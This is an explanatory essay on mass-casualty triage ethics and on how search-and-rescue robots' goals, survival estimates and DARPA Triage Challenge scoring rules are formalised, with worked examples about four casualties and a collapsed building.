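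A lottery gives all four an equal chance of the ambulance. It is quick, needs no information about the casualties and is hard to corrupt. But it is a poor way to choose between Ruth and Tom, because one time in four the ambulance would take Tom, who has a cut arm. Persad and colleagues would use lotteries only for people whose claims are roughly equal.

First come, first served favours people who can move quickly, so it isn't a natural lottery. Lerner and colleagues note that at many disasters the walking wounded reportedly get themselves to the nearest hospital and fill it before the badly injured arrive. Responders using SALT tell casualties to walk to a particular place partly to prevent this. Outside the apartment block, the order of arrival depends on who was nearest the door and where crews happened to dig.

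### Whether numbers count

Most triage systems assume that saving more people is better. The philosopher John Taurek disputed this in a 1977 essay, *Should the Numbers Count?* *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006) describes his central case, in which a rescuer has one supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it, while five other people need a fifth each. Taurek thought the larger number was no reason in itself to save the five, and that the rescuer might toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. The coin toss would save three people on average, while giving the drug to the five would always save five.

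*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) answers Taurek's arguments one by one. Taurek reasoned that if the drug were David's own, he could keep it without doing wrong, so a rescuer could also give it to him without doing wrong. Parfit replied that David may give special weight to his own life because it is his, but a rescuer who loses nothing either way has no such excuse. Parfit also pointed out that most people think they may keep their own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. By Taurek's reasoning, a rescuer would then have no duty to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm, and a medic could permissibly treat Lena's leg while Ruth suffocated.

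Taurek's deeper argument was that nobody experiences the sum of several people's suffering. Fifty people with mild headaches do not add up to one person with a migraine, and five deaths are not a loss five times as great for anyone. Parfit agreed that no single person feels the total, but thought the total was still meaningful. Someone can sensibly judge that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine, even though they never feel them all at once. Parfit saw no reason why adding should make sense within one life but not across several.

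Taurek's view still explains an intuition that adding up losses can miss. Most people would refuse to let one person die to spare others mild headaches, however many others there were. Parfit suggested another explanation, that people give priority to whoever would be worst off. Numbers could then still matter when everyone faces the same loss, as in the case of David and the five. Lawlor takes the middle position that numbers matter but rescuers need not always save the larger group.

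Services choose triage rules before anyone is hurt, which gives a further reason to save the five. If six people knew that one of them would be in David's position but not which one, a rule of saving the five would give each of them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in two from a coin toss. All six would have reason to prefer that rule. The argument is weaker for people who can predict that they will lose out. An old person with a weak heart may know in advance that a rule favouring good prospects will usually give them low priority.

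### Combining the principles

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is good enough. They propose the complete lives system, which combines saving the most lives, prognosis, priority for younger people, lotteries between similar candidates and, only in public health emergencies, priority for people whose work will save others. The system gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. They rank adolescents ahead of infants because adolescents have formed plans and have received years of care and education from others.

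Lena would probably come first because she is in the favoured age group and would benefit substantially. Omar is younger, but his prognosis is very poor. Ruth should come before Tom, even though she is older, because she gains far more from going now. Beyond that, the order depends on how much weight each principle gets, and the system sets no weights. It is meant as a framework, not an algorithm, which may be workable for a committee drawing up a policy over several months but not for a medic at the roadside.

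An obvious objection to favouring the young is that it discriminates against the old. Persad and colleagues reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone passes through each stage of life, and a 65-year-old has already had the years that a 25-year-old stands to lose. *Standing By Our Principles* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2010) also responds to the philosophers Kerstein and Bognar, who support putting the sickest first, take quality of life into account and offer a different reason for favouring adolescents over infants. Much disagreement therefore remains even among people who accept that principles must be combined.

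The system also fits disasters less well than it first appears to, because it was designed for treatments that are always scarce, such as donor organs. One of its claimed advantages is that identity documents establish age quickly, but people pulled from a collapsed building at night seldom have their documents. A medic would have to guess Ruth's age, and an error of fifteen years would change the order.

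### The expectant category

Expectant casualties are alive but have little chance of survival. On an ordinary day, an ambulance crew would do everything possible for them. Lerner and colleagues included the category in SALT because treating these casualties can mean that someone with a good chance of survival dies. They intended who counts as expectant to depend on the size of the incident and the available resources, and they recommend using the category only when there is not enough help for everyone.

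A shortage of resources affects triage in two ways. It lowers the casualty's own chance of survival, since Omar might live if a surgeon were ten minutes away. It also means that treating him can deprive others of care. With one ambulance, taking Omar means leaving Ruth. A second ambulance would still do more good carrying Lena, because it would raise her chance by 20 points and his by only 5. A third could take Omar without displacing anyone, and he should then no longer be classed as expectant, even though his injuries are the same. If a surgical team arrived that could raise his chance to 40%, he should move ahead of Lena.

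For this reason, Lerner and colleagues want responders to reassess expectant casualties often and make them easy to find again. They also allow less experienced responders to avoid using the expectant category and mark these people as immediate until someone more senior arrives. This protects Omar from a hasty judgement but leaves him competing with Ruth in the meantime.

The judgement is hard to standardise. SALT sets no threshold for "likely to survive", so one medic might give up at a 5% chance and another at 30%. *Palliative and end-of-life care on the battlefield*, a 2026 review, finds no standard definition of an expectant casualty in military medicine either, and warns that bias and moral distress may affect the decision. Mistakes are also hard to detect afterwards, because when an expectant casualty dies untreated, the death appears to confirm the medic's judgement.

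A triage system can withhold treatment from people even if it has no category for the dying. START labels people deceased if they do not breathe after one attempt to open the airway, though a crew with fewer casualties would try to revive some of them. Italy's CESIRA system has no category for the dead, because only physicians may declare death there. Australia's Homebush system has a category for the dying, which its designers added so that these casualties would receive comfort care.

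In a statement on disasters last revised in 2017, the World Medical Association (1994) held that a doctor may ethically stop trying to save someone "beyond emergency care" when the purpose is to save the greatest number. It told doctors to relieve the pain of those they could not save, treat them with dignity and, if possible, find someone to stay with them. In deciding whom to treat, doctors were to consider only medical condition and likely response to treatment. The Geneva Conventions similarly allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treatment first among the wounded in war.

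The WMA withdrew that statement in October 2023 and, at the same meeting, adopted another on public health emergencies, which covers a wide range of hazards. In ordinary circumstances, WMA (2023) gives priority to those in greatest need, provided they can benefit. In extreme conditions, doctors may set some people aside if others are more likely to benefit or if this would save more people. Triage must follow "open and defensible ethical principles" and rest mainly on factors directly relevant to a person's health. That requirement is hard to reconcile with ranking people by the years they have left, although Persad and colleagues would answer that a long life is itself a health outcome. The newer statement includes general duties to reduce suffering and show everyone equal respect, but gives no specific instruction about pain relief or company for those set aside.

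In practice, people set aside can receive no care at all. One aid worker interviewed for *Addressing obstacles to the inclusion of palliative care in humanitarian health projects* recalled that "literally nobody would care for their needs", because he was under so much pressure to help patients who might recover. The battlefield review found that most medical curricula it examined had no formal training in caring for the dying. A grey tag should mean that Omar gets pain relief and someone to sit with him, and that the medic examines him again when the ambulance comes back.

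## How can the goal of a search be written for a machine?

A robot that plans its own search needs a way to compare plans. Engineers usually give it an objective function, a formula that assigns each possible outcome a number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. Ideally the number would be lives saved. But during a search nobody knows who is alive or where they are, so the formula has to use estimates of where people may be, how well the sensors work and how long a trapped person can survive.

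### The chance of finding someone

Search theory began as a way to hunt submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces it to a US Navy research group of the Second World War, where the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out its main ideas. U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains them for rescuers. A search succeeds only if the person is in the area and the searchers detect them there, so:

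chance of success = chance the person is there × chance of detecting them if they are

Suppose one resident of the collapsed apartment block is still missing. The robot can search two areas, and there is a 10% chance that the person is in neither. The figures are invented.

| | Chance the person is there | Chance of detection | Time needed | Chance of success | Percentage points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
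| Area A | 60% | 50% | 30 minutes | 30% | 1.0 |
| Area B | 30% | 90% | 10 minutes | 27% | 2.7 |

The person is twice as likely to be in A, but the robot should search B first because each minute there adds more to the chance of finding them. Either order gives a 57% chance of success after 40 minutes, but much of that chance comes earlier if the robot starts with B.

Ranking areas by success per minute is a shortcut that can fail. If the battery lasts exactly 30 minutes and an unfinished search counts for nothing, the robot should choose A, which gives a 30% chance of success, compared with 27% for B.

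An unsuccessful search also provides information. The Coast Guard's rule is to multiply the searched area's probability by the chance that the searchers would have missed the person if they were there. If the robot finds nobody in B, B's probability falls from 30% to 3%. The probabilities now add up to 73%, and rescaling them to 100% puts A at 82%. If the robot then searches A and finds nobody, the probabilities become 70% for A, 7% for B and 23% for everywhere else. A second, equally effective pass through A would have a 35% chance of finding the person. That figure assumes the two passes are independent, which is doubtful if the same slab blocks the camera both times.

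The robot can use these numbers to decide when to stop or move on, which it could not do with only the goal "find survivors". For example, it can leave the building when another site offers a better chance of finding someone per minute. The Coast Guard guide adds that if searchers have built up a high chance of success without finding anyone, they may be looking in the wrong place.

### How long people stay alive

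The Coast Guard guide states that its method assumes survivors will stay alive until someone finds them. When the chance of survival falls quickly, the guide suggests minimising the time to detection instead.

*A^SAR* (Mugford and Gammell, 2025) presents software that does this for searches at sea. For each possible path, the software adds up the chance at each moment that the drone has still not found the person, and it looks for the path with the smallest total. In the apartment block, that total over 40 minutes is 31.9 minutes if the robot starts with B and 37 if it starts with A. In four simulated searches, the software's best paths scored 39% lower on average than the parallel tracks a certified search planner had drawn. In a single trial on Lake Ontario, a drone following one of the software's paths found a drifting manikin in 150 seconds, which shows that the method can work outside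 a simulation.

Minimising average time still counts every minute equally, but a minute matters much more to someone with a crushed chest than to someone unhurt behind a jammed door. In *A Model for Evaluating Life Span Characteristics of Entrapped Occupants*, Ohta, Murakami and colleagues (2004) estimated how long people trapped by an earthquake live without rescue. They based their figures on disaster medicine and the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan.

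| Injury | Mean survival time | Share of trapped people |
|---|---|---|
| Suffocation or fatal crushing | 5 minutes | 2% |
| Head or chest | 3 hours | 11% |
| Abdomen | 12 hours | 23% |
| Arms or legs | 1 day | 30% |
| None | 2.5 days | 34% |

Each group has a survival curve of a kind engineers use to model how machines wear out. The chance of being alive after *t* hours is exp(−(*t*/*T*)^3.71), where *T* is 3.32 hours for people with head and chest injuries and 66.5 hours for uninjured people. The curve stays nearly flat at first and then drops steeply.

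These curves are rough because the researchers had little information on how much survival times vary and assumed the same relative spread for every injury. They also report in their summary that survival falls to 80% within an hour and 50% in half a day, but their own figures give about 98% and 74%. The curves are least reliable for late survivors. They give an uninjured person almost no chance of surviving nine days, yet Associated Press' *After an earthquake, how long can trapped people survive?* (2026) describes a teenager and his grandmother who were found alive after nine days in Japan, and a girl in Haiti who survived for 15. A robot that used the curves to decide when to stop searching would have stopped before any of the three were found.

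Records of successful rescues can mislead in the opposite direction. *Evaluation of the demographic characteristics and general health status of earthquake survivors* surveyed people in one Turkish district after the 2023 earthquakes. Of the 331 who had been trapped, 46% were out within two hours and 98% within a day. But the survey left out everyone who died, and the times depend partly on how soon someone came to dig. The survey therefore cannot show the chance of survival for someone still trapped on the second day.

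Survival can nevertheless change the order of a search. Suppose the robot starts two hours after the collapse. The ceiling came down in A, so anyone there probably has a chest injury, while anyone in B is probably unhurt. For each area, the designers multiply the chance of success by the chance that the person is still alive when the robot finishes there, and then add the results:

- A first: 0.30 × 0.71 + 0.27 × 1.00 = 0.48 expected survivors
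- B first: 0.27 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.64 = 0.46 expected survivors

Area A now ranks slightly ahead of area B, because the unhurt person in B loses almost nothing by waiting another half hour, but ten minutes matter to the person in A.

The calculation assumes that finding someone is enough to save them. Murakami, Takemoto and Sakamoto analysed fire department records from the Kobe area in *Study on Search and Rescue Operations in the 1995 Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake*. Rescues took an average of 200 minutes in concrete and steel buildings and 115 minutes in detached wooden houses. The person in A would almost certainly die if crews needed another 200 minutes to free them and no medic could treat them before then. Only B would then add to the expected number of survivors, so the robot would have no reason to start with A. The same records show that people stayed alive longer in collapsed concrete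 and steel buildings than in wooden ones, so a planner also needs to know what the building was made of.

Survival curves for one kind of disaster do not fit another. The planning software in *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (2019) uses water temperature to estimate how long people will survive at sea. *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020* found that companions typically dug people out after 10 minutes and organised teams after 90, and that people rescued by companions were 2.9 times as likely to live.

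### Stopping to assess a casualty

Once a robot finds somebody, it can spend time assessing them or keep searching. The same objective function can score both options if the designers can estimate what an assessment would change.

Suppose the robot finds the woman under the stairs before it has searched either area. A ten-minute assessment would delay the rest of the search and lower the expected number of survivors there from 0.48 to 0.46. Suppose also that the assessment has a 20% chance of finding something crews would treat immediately, such as heavy bleeding, and that treatment would raise her chance of living by 50 percentage points. The assessment would then add 0.10 expected survivors, five times the 0.02 lost to the delay. It would be worthwhile as long as the chance of finding such an injury was above 4%.

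If the battery has only 40 minutes left, the assessment reduces the expected survivors from the search by far more, because the robot would afterwards have time for only one of the two areas. The best it could do there is 0.27 expected survivors, so the assessment would lose 0.21 and gain 0.10. The robot should therefore report her position and move on. Under the Kansas rule for a primary search, teams likewise call for others and keep searching.

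This formula gives no value to an assessment that changes nobody's decision, or to keeping a frightened person company. Designers who think company matters have to add it to the formula, or the robot will always leave as soon as it has nothing more to learn.

### The Sacco method

The Sacco method, which William Sacco and colleagues published in 2005, applies the same reasoning to casualties responders have already found. A responder scores each casualty from 0 to 4 on each of breathing rate, pulse rate and best movement in response to a command or pain, for a total of 0 to 12. Hospital trauma records supply the chance of survival for each total, and a panel of experts estimated how quickly the totals fall without treatment. A computer uses these figures, the number of ambulances and their journey times to find the order of transport with the most expected survivors.

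Suppose the one ambulance can make three trips, two hours apart, for three of the casualties outside the apartment block. The chances for all three trips are invented, and those for the first two are the same as the ones used earlier for these people.

| | Survival if taken now | After two hours | After four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (struggling to breathe) | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Lena (broken thigh) | 95% | 75% | 50% |
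| Omar (severe head injury) | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Taking Ruth, then Lena, then Omar gives 1.55 expected survivors, the highest of the six possible orders. Taking Omar first because he is the worst injured, then Ruth, then Lena, gives 0.75. Unlike START, the Sacco method ranks everyone, and it changes the ranking when more ambulances arrive.

The method's results depend heavily on estimates of how fast people get worse, which are its weakest part because they rest on expert opinion. If Ruth's chance after two hours were 60% instead of 20%, taking Lena first would do equally well. A decimal score can make such guesses look more exact than they are. The trauma records came mainly from people with blunt injuries, so they are a poor guide to burns or poisoning. The method also needs a working computer, a reasonably complete list of casualties and a reliable forecast of when ambulances will return,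 all of which are hard to get in the first hour. Its developers sold it commercially, which made it harder for outsiders to check.

The method also faces an ethical objection. It has no expectant category, but it puts someone like Omar last whenever others would benefit more, without any medic having to decide openly to set him aside. It counts only survival, so it gives no weight to pain or disability, or to other principles people might use to set priorities.

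The method is attractive for a robot because it uses three signs that a machine might measure by stand-off sensing. Any error in those measurements would carry directly into the ranking.

### Planning a route

The robot also has to count travel time, because areas are seldom side by side. Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor*, call uneven travel times crucial in search and rescue, although few researchers had included them because they make the problem so hard. If area B were 20 minutes' drive from the robot and A right beside it, reaching and searching B would take 30 minutes. B's rate would fall from 2.7 percentage points a minute to 0.9, and A would come first even without considering survival.

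Planners call this an orienteering problem. Each place offers a reward, and the robot has to collect as much as it can before its time or battery runs out. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) describes versions in which rewards change over time, which suits searches where people's chances of survival are falling. The reward for an area is then the chance the person is there, times the chance the robot detects them, times the chance they are still alive when it arrives. Stopping to search a low-value area on the way to a better one may lose more through delay than it gains.

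Ten places can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders, so planners often use software that finds a good route without proving it is the best. Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, ran several such methods side by side and let them share their best routes. They compared this planner with a simple rule that always sends a drone to the place offering the most probability per minute. In simulated missions, the planner found 56% of victims, while the simple rule found 49% despite making 44% more observations. The rule does worse for much the same reason as it did with the 30-minute battery, because the best next step can lead to a poor route overall.

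Updating the plan during the flight did not help in that test. A planner that fixed its route at the start found 59%, compared with 56% for the one that updated its route, a difference within chance. Every planner had the same total computing time, so replanning more often left less time for each plan. With more computing power on board, the result might be different.

Their objective function still doesn't measure lives saved. It leaves out how the chance of survival falls over time, so finding someone in the last minute counts as much as finding them in the first. Within any one plan, it also gives a second visit to a place the same credit as the first, although a good first look would leave much less chance of finding anyone on the second. Mugford and Gammell avoid this second problem by lowering the probability after each look, and they reward speed, but they too leave out how the chance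 of survival falls.

### Misleading proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The number of victims found is a proxy for lives saved that is easy to count and explain, but it also rewards a robot for finding the people who need it least. A robot might report three people in ten minutes on top of the rubble, all of them already visible to neighbours, or spend half an hour inside and find one person nobody else would have reached. Measured by victims found per minute, the surface search scores nine times higher, even if it saves nobody.

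Such cases are common. As Murphy and colleagues noted, most survivors are on the surface or easy to see. Murakami and colleagues estimated that local people carried out about 67% of rescues in Kobe, or 45% under a different assumption about how many of the injured had been trapped. A better measure would count how much each find raises someone's chance of living compared with not using the robot. This is harder to estimate, but even a rough guess would be enough to direct the robot inside.

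Scoring a robot by how many people it finds also encourages it to report anything that might be a person. Each false alarm can send a second team across dangerous rubble to check, so the formula should include a penalty for each one. Mugford and Gammell designed their planner on the assumption that there are no false alarms. DARPA's contest designers faced similar choices when deciding what to award points for.

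Likelihood maps can mislead even when the formula is right. A map based on phone signals will favour people with working phones. Suppose two blocks each have ten people trapped, but nine phones are sending signals from the first and three from the second. A map that only counts signals puts 75% of the probability on the first block, though it holds half the trapped people. People with no phone, a flat battery or a thick slab overhead do not show up, and more phones go silent every hour.

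Districts with good records have a similar advantage. Dantas and colleagues propose building their maps from past incidents, specialists' advice and the latest sightings, and their example uses a digital map of flood risk in the city of São Paulo. A settlement that surveyors had missed would look safer on such a map than it was. Associated Press reported that after the August 2026 earthquake in western Colombia, authorities placed most of the deaths in four cities but had less information about rural areas. A robot that treated missing reports as a sign of safety would keep searching the cities, and its finds there would bias the next map further toward them.

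Dantas and colleagues tested how much a bad map matters by simulating several kinds.

| Map given to the planner | Victims found |
|---|---|
| Exact | 52% |
| Large random errors | 41% |
| Moderate bias | 45% |
| No information (every place equally likely) | 38% |
| Strong bias | 20% |

Random errors did fairly little harm because they were scattered, so the most likely places still stood out. A strong bias consistently sent the drones to the wrong places, and they found about half as many victims as with no information. The researchers advise treating every place as equally likely when the information is highly doubtful. But a moderately biased map was still better than none, so their results do not support discarding every biased map.

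Combining several people's opinions does not necessarily fix a bad map. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* proves that merging several maps before planning can give a lower true chance of success than making a plan from each map and combining the plans. It also proves that the true chance approaches certainty if the search continues forever, but this is little help when the missing person has only a few hours to live.

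### Weights, limits and priorities

Designers usually want a robot to do several things at once, such as save lives, protect responders, search neglected districts and return with a map. They can combine these aims in three main ways.

A weighted sum gives each aim points and adds them up. It lets the robot give up a little of one aim for a lot of another, which is often sensible, and it lets people inspect the exchange rate. But somebody has to choose that rate, and small amounts accumulate. If an expected survivor earns 1 point and each street mapped earns 0.05, then mapping 20 streets counts as much as one expected survivor. This might never matter in a small village, but in a city with thousands of streets the robot could spend the day mapping while people die.

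Hard limits rule out some plans. A robot may have to stay out of a wing that the safety officer has closed, or keep enough battery to return. Such limits are easy to state and check, but the robot must obey them no matter what it gives up. A robot that must turn back at 20% battery will keep heading back even if it hears a voice at 19%. Limits can also contradict each other, leaving the robot with no permitted plan, as when it must stay in radio contact and also search a basement where no signal reaches.

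A robot given a minimum requirement may do little more than meet it. In another simulation, with one drone and ten places, Dantas and colleagues had the planner find the shortest route that collected a set amount of probability. With a very low minimum, the planner kept choosing short routes over ground that was easy to reach, and the drone made 126 observations but found only 5% of victims. It found 65% with the highest minimum, and 80% when the goal was to maximise probability within a generous time limit. It found 92% when it maximised probability for the first half of the mission and then switched to short routes with a minimum. Changing the goal partway brought no benefit with two or three drones, so the switch may not be worth the added complexity for a larger team.

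A strict priority order avoids exchange rates by ranking the aims. The robot compares plans on the most important aim and considers the next one only to break a tie, so no amount of mapping can outweigh a life. But estimates almost never tie exactly, so the lower aims may never affect the choice. If protecting responders comes first, a plan with a 1.0% risk to them beats one with a 1.1% risk, even if the second would save three more people.

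One fix is to treat small differences as ties, for example by ignoring differences in risk of up to half a percentage point, but this can make the robot's preferences circular.

| Plan | Risk to responders | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 1 |
| Q | 1.4% | 2 |
| R | 1.8% | 3 |

Q beats P because their risks count as equal and Q saves more people. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because the gap in risk is too large to ignore. Software can avoid this circle by finding the safest plan, keeping every plan within half a point of it and choosing the one that saves the most people. The robot would then choose Q. But if a blocked passage made P impossible, Q would become the safest plan, R would fall within the margin and the robot would switch to R, although nothing about Q or R had changed.

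Each method fails in a different way, so designers can sensibly combine them. At the apartment block, closed areas and the battery reserve could be hard limits, since people can check them and have good reason not to trade them away. The robot could then choose the remaining plan with the most expected survivors, subject to a minimum amount of searching in places where information is poor. It could use mapping as a tiebreaker between plans whose expected survivors are nearly equal. Starting with A and starting with B differ by only 0.02, which easily counts as nearly equal when survival estimates are as rough as the ones from Kobe.

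## How well do robots perform triage, and what were they scored on?

Most of the evidence on robotic triage comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2026. Teams earned points for finding and assessing casualties, played by actors and manikins, in mock disasters. To score the teams, DARPA had to turn the aim of helping medics save lives into formulas. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) gives the formulas for the final.

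The contest simulates the first few minutes of a mass-casualty incident. The robots report where people are and who seems to be in the most danger, so medics can go to the most urgent casualties first.

### Assessing people without touching them

DARPA did not let the contest robots touch casualties or clear rubble, so the robots could not feel for a pulse or open an airway as a medic using START would. Ground robots had to stay at least two metres away and drones one to ten metres, depending on their weight, or officials would order an emergency stop. Teams relied on cameras, radar and microphones, and used loudspeakers to ask casualties to speak or move.

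*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* describes several ways a University of Pennsylvania team tried to measure heart rate. One method used software to count heartbeats in a ten-second video by detecting very slight changes in skin colour, which occur because blood absorbs green light. The software often took 45 seconds to run and frequently failed when the robot had no clear view of skin. The team also tried a neural network that other researchers had trained mostly on videos of clearly visible faces. Its answers looked plausible, and the team used it in the 2024 event, but later found that it tended to give 72 to 78 beats a minute regardless of the true rate. This error would hide the people triage is meant to find, such as someone whose heart is racing from blood loss.

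Radar can detect the tiny chest movements that a heartbeat causes, even in the dark, but any larger movement masks them. In 2025 the team used radar and had the robot ask casualties to keep still, but someone who is confused or in severe pain may not do so.

Breathing was easier to measure. A thermal camera can track the warm air leaving the nostrils, and in the team's tests its readings agreed with those from a chest-worn sensor about 90% of the time. But the camera needs a clear view of the face, and the surrounding air must be at least 5°F (about 3°C) warmer or cooler than the breath and skin.

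The team used its own test data to compare how well three kinds of image-reading software recognised injuries. The table gives the best result for each finding.

| Finding | Accuracy of the best software |
|---|---|
| Head injury | 83.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6% |
| Torso injury | 74.6% |
| Arm injury | 68.7% |
| Leg injury | 64.2% |
| Severe haemorrhage | 50.5% |

The software only had to decide whether severe haemorrhage was present, so tossing a coin would have been right half the time. This was the worst result for haemorrhage, the finding where speed matters most. The software was trained on about 500 actors and manikins made up to look injured, so its accuracy on real wounds could be different.

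Clothing, rubble and posture all cause errors. A coat hides the skin that the camera method needs, and the thermal camera can't see the face of a casualty who has turned away. The software also treats detections within two metres of each other as the same person, so it could count two casualties lying side by side as one. DARPA deliberately included groups with overlapping limbs.

Skin tone could also affect how well the camera method works, because the method finds skin by searching for a set range of colours and then measures the light reflected from it. The Pennsylvania team does not report its results by skin tone, so we can't tell from them whether the method works better on some people than on others, or by how much.

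### Filling in missing findings

Sensors often produce no answer. Carnegie Mellon's team, Chiron, had software that looked for nine findings on each casualty, such as severe haemorrhage, a head wound or closed eyes. In two runs at the 2024 event, with 20 casualties in total, it produced answers for 55 of the 180 findings. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* describes how the team filled in most of the rest.

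The triage system used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how findings affect each other, with a probability for each connection. The engineers had no suitable data to learn these probabilities from, so they interviewed three emergency medicine experts and turned their judgements into numbers. A strong connection, such as a lost leg causing severe haemorrhage, got a probability of 80% to 95%, and a moderate one got 40% to 60%. For example, if the robot saw a head wound but could not see the eyes, the network gave a 70% chance that the eyes were closed.

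| | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings answered, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct findings | 25 | 96 |
| Correct findings as a share of 180 | 14% | 53% |

Roughly three-quarters of the improvement from the network came from answering more findings. Accuracy on the findings it answered rose only from about 45% to 56%, and if the software had answered 171 findings at its original accuracy, it would have got about 78 right.

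This can still help a medic who knows which findings the robot observed and which it inferred. Someone will look if a finding is left blank, but may not if the robot confidently guesses "no severe haemorrhage". The researchers want future versions to show operators how uncertain each assessment is.

The network did best on respiratory distress, with 16 of 20 casualties correct, and head injuries, with 15. It got 12 right for severe haemorrhage and seven for speech. The researchers compared these results with random answers, but always giving the most common answer would be a harder baseline to beat. If 16 of the 20 casualties were breathing normally, software that always answered "no distress" would also have scored 16.

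Errors can also spread through the network. The tested version treated each detector's answer as fact, so a false report of an amputation could lead it to wrongly infer a haemorrhage. The researchers had not seen this happen, but 20 casualties are too few to rule it out, and they left out a third run because of a hardware failure.

The network's 53% is not directly comparable with the 73% that Franc and colleagues found for people using START, because the network was scored on each of nine findings and the people on choosing one overall category. But when a robot gets nearly half the findings wrong or leaves them blank, its findings are a weak basis for choosing a category.

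### Guessing in the earlier events

In the 2024 scoring, a team could earn up to 12 points per casualty for these nine findings, with extra credit for spotting haemorrhage or respiratory distress quickly. Wrong answers lost no points, so teams had an incentive to answer every item, even if they had to guess.

In 2025 DARPA introduced penalties for wrong answers, which its *Systems Competition* lists. A correct answer on severe haemorrhage or respiratory distress earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. Each answer on alertness gained or lost 2 points, and each answer on injuries to a part of the body gained or lost 1. Under these rules, Chiron's 2024 answers would have scored 84 points with the network and 18 without it, excluding location, vital signs and bonuses. The network would therefore have been worth using even with penalties. But its answers on alertness would have lost 22 points,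 because most of them were wrong, so leaving them blank would have given a higher score.

The haemorrhage penalty was too small to discourage guessing. A coin toss between "present" and "absent" would earn 1 point on average, so guessing was always better than not answering. Missing a fatal haemorrhage lost a team the same 2 points as reporting one that wasn't there, although a miss could kill someone and a false report might only waste a medic's time. Wrong heart rates lost no points, and any answer within five beats of the true rate earned one. A program that always answered 75 would have earned a point for everyone with a heart rate between 70 and 80, much like the neural network that the Pennsylvania team stopped using.

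### The gates in the 2026 final

For the final, DARPA tested separate skills in four short courses called gates. In Gate 1, robots had 15 minutes to find as many casualties as possible. The formula was:

score = 100 × sum of (*L* − 0.5*K*) ÷ (*C* × *T*)

Every five seconds, the scoring system took the number of casualties found so far (*L*) and subtracted half the number of false reports so far (*K*). It added up the results and divided the sum by the highest possible total, the number of casualties (*C*) times the number of five-second intervals (*T*, here 180). A negative score became zero.

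An early find scores more points because it counts in more intervals. With 20 casualties, finding one after three minutes is worth 4 points, compared with 1 point after 12 minutes. A false report loses half the points that a correct one would gain at the same moment. If the robot's chance of being right is *p*, reporting raises its expected score when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/2, or above one-third. This threshold stays the same throughout the run because the reward and the penalty shrink in proportion.

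Waiting can still be better. Suppose the robot has 12 minutes left and is 60% sure that a shape under a tarpaulin is a person. Reporting it at once would earn 1.6 points on average, while looking for another minute and becoming certain would earn 2.2. If the robot is more than 86% sure, the extra minute loses more points than it gains, even before counting the delay to other finds. DARPA also limited the number of reports without telling teams the limit, so a doubtful report might use up one needed for a real casualty.

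Gate 1 is a fairly good proxy for the first step in saving lives, since nobody can treat a person they have not found. But it gives equal credit for every casualty, including the dead and those in plain view, and the penalty for a false alarm is always half the credit for a find. That penalty may be too high in an open field and far too low in an unstable building.

In Gate 2, teams knew where the casualties were and had five minutes to put each into one of five categories:

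- urgent, with severe haemorrhage
- urgent, with an airway or breathing problem
- non-urgent and able to walk
- non-urgent and unable to walk
- deceased

The formula is the same, with correct categories replacing casualties found and wrong categories replacing false reports, so the one-third threshold still applies. A correct "deceased" scores as much as a correct "haemorrhage" reported at the same time, and calling a bleeding person non-urgent loses no more points than calling a walking person urgent.

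This rewards robots for doing the easy cases first. Suppose a robot has eleven casualties to classify. Ten can walk and take ten seconds each, while the eleventh is bleeding heavily and takes a minute. The robot scores 78 if it starts with the walkers and 63 if it starts with the bleeding casualty. The higher-scoring order delays the report on the bleeding casualty from one minute to two minutes and 40 seconds, although DARPA defines this category as needing treatment within five minutes. Responders using SALT leave people who can walk until last.

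In Gate 3, robots reported injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, each worth a third of the score, and earned no points for speed. DARPA scored each part by dividing the number of correct answers by the total of correct, wrong and missing ones. For alertness and evacuation priority, a missing answer lowers the score as much as a wrong one, so a robot should always guess. For injuries, not reporting one on an uninjured leg doesn't lower the score, so a robot should report an injury only above a certain confidence, which depends on how well the team is doing. A team scoring 50% on injuries gains by reporting any injury it is more than one-third sure of, while a team with a perfect score should be more than half sure.

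Gate 4 used the same kind of ratio for heart and breathing rates. To qualify for the $12,500 prize, a team had to get both rates right for at least three casualties. The other gate prizes required teams to find 60% of casualties or classify 60% correctly, which stopped them from winning with a few lucky guesses.

DARPA barred team members from helping with any of the assessments, including by marking a person in an image, taking a photograph, or confirming or rejecting a category the software had proposed. This is a sensible way to test the software, but a fire service using the same robot would want a paramedic to correct obvious mistakes. The gate scores therefore do not measure how well people and machines would do together.

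### How the final ranked casualties

The final used one set of definitions to decide who needed treatment at the scene and another to decide whom to evacuate first. Applying both to the four people outside the apartment block gives a surprising result.

| Casualty | Treatment category | Evacuation priority |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (struggling to breathe, answers questions) | Urgent, airway | 3 |
| Omar (severe head injury, unresponsive) | Non-urgent, unable to walk | 1 |
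| Lena (broken thigh, alert) | Non-urgent, unable to walk | 3 |
| Tom (cut forearm, walking) | Non-urgent, able to walk | 4 |

Under the treatment categories, Ruth is urgent because she breathes more than 35 times a minute. Omar is non-urgent unless he is bleeding heavily or gasping, because alertness does not affect the category. Evacuation priority, however, depends almost entirely on alertness. Anyone who is alive and completely unresponsive has priority 1, so Omar would get the only ambulance, while Ruth would share third place with Lena. With the invented survival chances used earlier, sending Omar instead of Ruth would lower the expected number of survivors by about 0.5.

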